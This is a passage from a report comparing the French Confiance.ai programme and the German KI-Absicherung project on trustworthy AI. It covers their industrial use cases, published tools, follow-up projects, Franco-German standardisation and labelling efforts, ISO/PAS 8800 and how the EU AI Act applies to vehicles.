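Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles in outdoor yards. It had trained its model mainly on sunny daytime images, so the counts got worse at night and in rain or snow. The partners cleaned up the images instead of retraining the model. Their NeuralDE software removes raindrops and snowflakes and makes night scenes look like day. SystemX's 2024 release reports precision above 98 percent. IRT SystemX's *A driving force for responsible AI to transform the industry of tomorrow* (2025) reports the same figure as accuracy and says the night-time error was halved.

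Precision is the share of detected bottles that are really there, so a counter that missed a tenth of the bottles could still have perfect precision. SystemX also reports that Air Liquide has put NeuralDE into production, which makes it the programme's clearest practical success. Using the technique for driving without new evidence would be risky because software that removes snowflakes from images might also remove part of a distant pedestrian, and a car could not correct that mistake with a recount.

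Thales worked on detecting objects of interest in aerial images. It added synthetic images to its training data, checked the algorithm, and monitored performance using the attributes the method recommends. SystemX calls these "initial steps" towards industrial use and gives no error rates.

The closest match to the German project was Valeo's use case on understanding road scenes. Braunschweig and colleagues list it among the programme's first use cases, as a two-dimensional vision problem solved with neural networks, but do not describe the network, the data or any result. The Association's summary includes object detection for autonomous driving among the validated use cases but gives no figures. SystemX reports that Valeo integrated DQM, the programme's library for measuring data quality, into its own engineering method. Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM*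 (2023) reports that the EU project AI4CCAM drew on Confiance.ai for a method specific to automated driving. People in the car industry evidently found the work useful, but these accounts contain no measurements that can be compared with KI-Absicherung's.

Confidentiality may be part of the reason. Braunschweig and colleagues expected some partners to withhold their use cases and try the tools on them privately. They argued that these cases would be almost more useful than shared ones, since they would show that the method works on problems it was not designed for. That is true for the company concerned, but outsiders cannot verify the result.

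### What the programme published

In March 2024 the partners opened a public website, the body of knowledge, which holds the method and a catalogue of components. The catalogue has nine sets:

- end-to-end engineering
- data lifecycle
- model and component lifecycle
- component evaluation
- component deployment
- management of systems in operation
- robustness
- explainability
- uncertainty quantification

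Mangeant counts 13 industrial use cases, more than 50 software components, more than 130 guides and methods, and 85 scientific publications. The Association gives nearly the same numbers for guidelines and tools, but it inherited the programme's catalogue, so its numbers are not an independent check.

DebiAI helps engineers look for biases in a dataset, and TADkit compares ways of spotting anomalies in measurements taken over time. Puncc adds error margins to predictions. Instead of a single answer, it can return a set of answers that contains the right one in, say, 95 percent of cases, provided that new data resemble the data used for calibration. Although TADkit has an open licence, it was not ready for factory use in 2025, when SystemX put it at technology readiness level 3, which on the usual nine-point scale means an experimental proof of concept.

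### Can one method suit any business?

Acceptable risk differs between sectors, which complicates the claim in SystemX's 2024 release that the method "can be applied to any business". A missed gas bottle makes an inventory inaccurate, a missed weld defect may weaken a car, and a missed pedestrian may be killed. The programme's own researchers accept part of this objection in their 2023 paper on scoring, where they write that the assessment of trustworthiness depends on the field and needs adapting to it.

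SystemX argues in the release that the method can address the same types of technical problem in any industry. Most of the work is plausibly shared, because engineers in every sector have to document their data, test the effect of blur and notice when conditions change. But industries could differ in the maximum failure rate, the kind of backup and the evidence that a regulator will accept, which determine whether a product may go on sale.

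Thales's 2026 lifecycle sensibly uses the programme's W-shaped cycle for the general sequence of work and aviation standards for implementing aircraft functions. The claim that the method applies to any business is sound for the sequence of work and the toolbox, but manufacturers can't rely on the method to determine when a system is safe enough.

### PRISSMA and the approval of vehicles

For road vehicles, France gave much of the sector-specific work to PRISSMA, the *Grand Défi*'s separate project on evaluating automated mobility. PRISSMA's *The project* lists two main use cases, shuttles and delivery robots. The project covered the vehicles together with roadside equipment and remote supervision, and worked in partnership with the Ministry of Ecological Transition. LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, counts about twenty partners, including Valeo, SystemX and the vehicle-testing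 company Utac Ceram. KI-Absicherung had no vehicle-testing company among its partners.

PRISSMA delivered a method for evaluating vehicles in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, and for checking that an update has not made a system worse. Its researchers tried out the simulation tests, including one on Valeo's urban driving, and took existing prototypes onto open roads to see whether the method was workable. PRISSMA also drew up examples of the evidence a manufacturer would have to supply for approval.

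*Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), PRISSMA's white paper, assumes that the AI components work and have already been rigorously validated, that their training is finished, and that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. PRISSMA therefore takes as given roughly what KI-Absicherung hoped to achieve.

Confiance.ai is only a partial French counterpart to KI-Absicherung. The German project's partners started from the risk of a car hitting a pedestrian and derived requirements for the neural network from it. Confiance.ai supplied general methods for validating a component, while PRISSMA studied the vehicle and its approval. Because PRISSMA's work assumes that the pedestrian detector has been validated, a French shuttle maker would still have to connect the two programmes by showing that this holds for its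 own detector.

### The Association and CSIA

The European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains Confiance.ai's method and tools. It was founded in Brussels in September 2025 as a non-profit, after a trial year led by Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. The trial year produced about 30 open-source releases, and more than 30 organisations joined. The Association aims to help companies build and run trustworthy AI systems. It publishes the tools under open licences, trains and supports engineers, and shares the cost of maintenance among its members. For 2026 it planned to recruit more widely and add tools from its members.

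The programme had left generative AI out of its scope. In June 2026 IRT SystemX launched CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), a 48-month follow-up project to extend the method to generative and hybrid AI. Hybrid AI here includes neural networks coupled with physical models or with logical rules. The partners plan to test their work on about ten use cases and to add the results to the Association's catalogue. SystemX has described three of the use cases:

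- a chatbot that answers questions about past flights
- a system that helps air traffic controllers to order arrivals and departures
- a tool that proposes routes for ships

None of the three involves a road vehicle. CSIA's industrial partners at launch were Naval Group, Octopize, Safenai, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. Renault and Valeo were not among them, although the consortium remains open to new members.

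## How did the French and German plans for standards fit together?

France and Germany each wrote a national plan for AI standards. In 2022, Confiance.ai agreed to develop a joint label with the German technology association VDE, not with the KI-Absicherung consortium. The label was meant to support the EU's AI Act, most of which does not apply directly to cars.

### The national roadmaps

A standardisation roadmap is a national plan that lists which AI standards exist, which are missing and which to write first. Germany published its first in November 2020 and a second edition in December 2022. DIN, the national standards institute, and DKE, the standards body for electrical engineering, wrote the first edition with the economics ministry, which was also funding part of KI-Absicherung. In France, the *Grand Défi* that included Confiance.ai gave AFNOR the job of writing a roadmap.

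| | Germany, 2020 | Germany, 2022 | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | About 300 experts in seven working groups | More than 570 experts in nine working groups | 260 organisations and experts consulted in summer 2021 |
| Content | Over 70 needs, five recommendations | Over 116 needs, six recommendations | Six areas for new work |
| Mobility | A working group on mobility and logistics | A working group and one of the six recommendations | No separate area |

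The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by DIN and DKE, made five recommendations, none specifically about vehicles. The one closest to KI-Absicherung's work called for a national programme, "Trusted AI", to develop repeatable tests of properties such as robustness and functional safety. DIN and DKE argued that the lack of reliable quality criteria and test procedures put the technology's economic growth at risk. They also wanted a quick initial check of whether an AI system could threaten people's rights, so that developers of harmless systems could work freely.

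In the second edition, DIN and DKE turned the testing idea into a proposal for a certification programme covering trustworthy AI in every sector. They also added a recommendation to make AI in mobility secure and trusted "through best practices and assurance". This closely matches the aim of KI-Absicherung, which had ended six months earlier. The project may well have influenced the recommendation, since Wolfgang Wahlster, a publisher of both editions, was from DFKI, one of the project's partners. But car safety engineers had many other reasons to ask for the same thing.

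The French state committed €1.2 million to AFNOR's task, according to ActuIA. AFNOR's six areas were:

- definitions, requirements and measures for safety, security, robustness, explainability, transparency and fairness
- quality and risk management in companies that use AI
- human oversight and the reporting of incidents
- the skills of certification bodies
- digital tools, above all simulation
- easier access to standards

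ActuIA's account mentions cars only because a minister, Cédric O, named them alongside aeronautics and space as fields that need trusted AI. AFNOR's work on simulation would still be useful to car makers. It wanted standards for qualifying simulations, which means showing that they are good enough for their purpose. KI-Absicherung's partners needed something like this when they trained detectors on rendered pedestrians.

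The two countries' plans were largely compatible. For example, a German certification programme would need competent certifiers, and AFNOR wanted standards for certifiers' skills. Both countries meant to work through the same committees. The German list was intended as input for European and international standards bodies, according to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*, and AFNOR planned to work through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The main difference was that the German roadmaps had separate working groups for sectors such as mobility and medicine, while AFNOR's areas, like Confiance.ai's method, applied across industries.

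AFNOR also had trouble getting companies to take part. ActuIA reports that French firms, especially smaller ones, seemed uninterested in standards even though they worried about complying with regulation.

### The 2021 position paper

The first joint text came out in May 2021, a month after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The 12-page *Franco-German position paper on "Speeding up Industrial AI and Trustworthiness"* (Chiaroni, Zillner and Södergård, 2021) summarised discussions from Franco-German workshops and invited comments. Chiaroni edited it with Sonja Zillner of Siemens.

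Their framework grouped the priorities for research and deployment. One group covered tools and methods for designing, testing, validating and maintaining AI functions, which was also Confiance.ai's work programme. Another covered demonstrations that AI could be built into new products and services.

The editors also discussed conformity assessment, which means checking that a product meets stated requirements. They wanted assessment schemes to link risk management and the requirements for function and trustworthiness to industrial processes. A manufacturer might then gather the evidence an assessor needs while developing a product, when problems are still cheap to fix. Standards were to play a "central role", but the paper's abstract does not single out any to write first. The editors thought the whole plan would cost more than private companies could afford and asked for government and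 European support.

Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure initiative, reported that the framework combined national efforts with existing European roadmaps, but the abstract names neither Confiance.ai nor KI-Absicherung. The editors' other roles suggest that the closest national efforts were the state initiative behind Confiance.ai, which Chiaroni oversaw, and VDE's trust standard, written by a group that included Zillner. Zillner's employer, Siemens, was not a partner in KI-Absicherung.

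### A label by 2023

Confiance.ai and VDE announced a memorandum of cooperation in Paris on 10 October 2022. They planned to create a Franco-German label for trustworthy AI in 2023 and then extend it to the rest of Europe. Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022) reports that the partners would first agree on a common frame of reference, consisting of the features an AI system needs, a way to evaluate them and performance indicators.

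VDE is easy to confuse with the VDA, the car makers' association that initiated KI-Absicherung. VDE's group had ten partners: Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF, the testing company TÜV SÜD, the think tank iRights.Lab and four academic institutions, one of them an ethics centre. None was a car maker. Only Bosch had also been a partner in KI-Absicherung, so the agreement did little to connect the French method with the German safety argument.

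### How VDE rates a product

VDE brought an existing scheme to the partnership. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) set it out on behalf of VDE's group in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels of the scheme.

The five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. These are too abstract to measure, so the group divided each into criteria. One criterion for transparency is the documentation of datasets. An indicator is a question about a criterion, such as whether the developer has documented where the data came from. The observables are the possible answers, graded from A to G. A developer earns an A for structured datasheets that describe in detail who collected the data and how, and a G for no documentation.

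An assessor then combines the grades into a rating for each value. Simple averaging could hide a serious failure, as it can in the trust scores that Confiance.ai's researchers proposed. VDE's scheme therefore makes some indicators, called negative anchors, necessary conditions. *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023) gives the question about the data's origin as an example.

Suppose A is worth 6 points and G is worth 0, and a product gets one G, for undocumented data, and two As. Its average is (0 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 4, or a C. If the question about the data's origin is a negative anchor, the two As cannot compensate for the G, and the product stays in a low band, such as E to G. Positive anchors are sufficient conditions, and meeting one can make up for not meeting certain other conditions.

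The anchors make the rating harder to game, but it is still not a safety standard. Hauschke and Hildebrandt explain that the description is independent of the product's risk and sets no minimum requirements. A film recommender and a pedestrian detector could both earn a B for reliability, although only the detector's failures can kill someone. Companies and governments can set their own minimum grades, and Hallensleben, who headed VDE's AI work, calls the acceptable level a political decision that each jurisdiction makes differently. KI-Absicherung's researchers had similarly left it to society and the law to define acceptable risk.

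### What happened to the label

The partners missed their 2023 target. In July of that year, Hallensleben said the Franco-German work was still being consolidated. To get the label, he said, a company would join an "AI Trust Alliance", register its product, and then either declare its own compliance or pay an approved body for an audit. The alliance was still "under construction".

The next result, a joint specification for assessing trustworthy AI, was no longer purely Franco-German. The IEEE Standards Association (2024), part of the international engineers' organisation IEEE, announced it in November 2024. The Association had developed it with VDE, IRT SystemX (Confiance.ai's coordinator) and Positive AI, a French organisation with its own assessment framework. The specification grades a system on six principles, including technical robustness and safety, and the Association presented it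 as a foundation for an "upcoming" label.

The specification draws on IEEE's certification scheme, VDE's standard and Positive AI's framework. SystemX took part, but the announcement presents the French programme as a participant and does not list Confiance.ai's end-to-end method as a source. The method may still have influenced the text indirectly.

The partners gave the specification to IEEE to turn into a formal standard. On 22 April 2026, the IEEE working group approved a first draft, which produces seven separate scores and is meant to support a rating service and a certification programme. VDE's current overview of its trust schemes lists its own 2022 standard, an independent audit service and a quality standard from MISSION KI, a German national initiative, but no Franco-German label. It seems the partners never issued the label they had announced.

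MISSION KI used the joint specification in developing its own standard. Fraunhofer IAIS, the scientific coordinator of KI-Absicherung, also worked on that standard, so it connected the two strands of German work. But the standard is of little use for pedestrian detection. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes it as a voluntary standard for AI systems below the EU's high-risk threshold, intended especially for start-ups and smaller firms.

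### Later cooperation

In February 2025 the French government's *France 2030* (2025) announced a foundation to spread Confiance.ai's work internationally. It named VDE and DFKI, a former KI-Absicherung partner, among the organisations creating the foundation. The resulting European Trustworthy AI Association says its participants include research laboratories in Germany but does not name them, so DFKI's role in it is unclear.

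Fraunhofer coordinated a separate Franco-German report on industrial AI with the French research organisations Inria and IMT, and presented it in April 2026. The report covers seven areas, none of them about driving: computing infrastructure, sovereignty and regulation, healthcare, manufacturing, media, energy, and food and farming.

### KI-Absicherung and ISO/PAS 8800

KI-Absicherung's partners aimed at standards specifically for vehicles. When the project ended in 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to ASAM, an industry body that standardises data formats and tools for vehicle development, and to the committee writing ISO/PAS 8800. The announcement did not name a particular ASAM standard, so the ASAM half of the plan is difficult to check.

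ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full standard. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles and covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. It therefore brings together, for AI, the hazards that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat separately.

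Much of the ISO document's structure would be familiar to KI-Absicherung's partners. One chapter covers assurance arguments, with sections on categories of evidence and on the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. Other chapters cover deriving safety requirements for the AI, analysing datasets, and retraining and reapproving a system that is already on the road. The August 2024 draft also had an annex with an example argument for supervised machine learning, the kind used to train pedestrian detectors. The annex shows engineers where to justify their confidence in an assumption (such as the realism of artificial blur), an inference or a piece of evidence.

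These similarities show that ISO adopted the same general approach, but not that the approach came from KI-Absicherung, since safety engineers were using assurance cases long before the project began. More direct evidence comes from four Bosch researchers. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) write that their "safety concerns", a list of the underlying sources of a network's insufficiencies, inspired the then-upcoming ISO/PAS 8800. However, they were describing the influence of their own idea, and even if they are right, an idea from one partner is not necessarily a result of the whole project. KI-Absicherung plausibly shaped the specification, but none of this evidence ties a particular passage to the project.

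KI-Absicherung's successor, Safe AI Engineering, may have a second chance to contribute. It was still under way when ISO moved the specification to its revision stage in February 2026, and the project's results could be useful for the chapter on retraining.

### Confiance.ai and the AI Act

Confiance.ai's partners looked to the AI Act instead. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as data quality, robustness and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes these standards for AI. Hallensleben chaired it in 2023, which helped VDE's group understand what a label would have to match. A working group of the European Trustworthy AI Association now organises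 contributions to CEN-CENELEC and ISO.

The standards have been slow to arrive. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of work on one of the central documents to April 2024 and lists its first part as a 2026 draft. Following a draft does not give a company a presumption of compliance. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the BDI, the main federation of German industry, asked the EU to extend the deadlines for high-risk systems and to align the Act better with sector-specific laws.

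Cars face a more basic obstacle. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves AI in cars mainly to the type-approval laws, which require an authority to approve each new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The Act lists these laws in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2(2) its detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to the products these laws cover. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles.

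A car maker therefore cannot get its pedestrian detector approved by following a harmonised standard under the AI Act. It has to satisfy the type-approval authority, and ISO/PAS 8800 is more useful for that. The specification has no legal force of its own, but it gives the manufacturer a recognised way to organise its evidence. The AI Act could still affect cars later through the Commission's technical rules, and a harmonised standard on robustness might then serve as a model.

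This weakens the case for Confiance.ai's route in other industries too. The Act treats civil aviation similarly to cars, and it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to Airbus's aircraft, Naval Group's warships or Renault's cars, which are among the most safety-critical products that the programme's core partners make.
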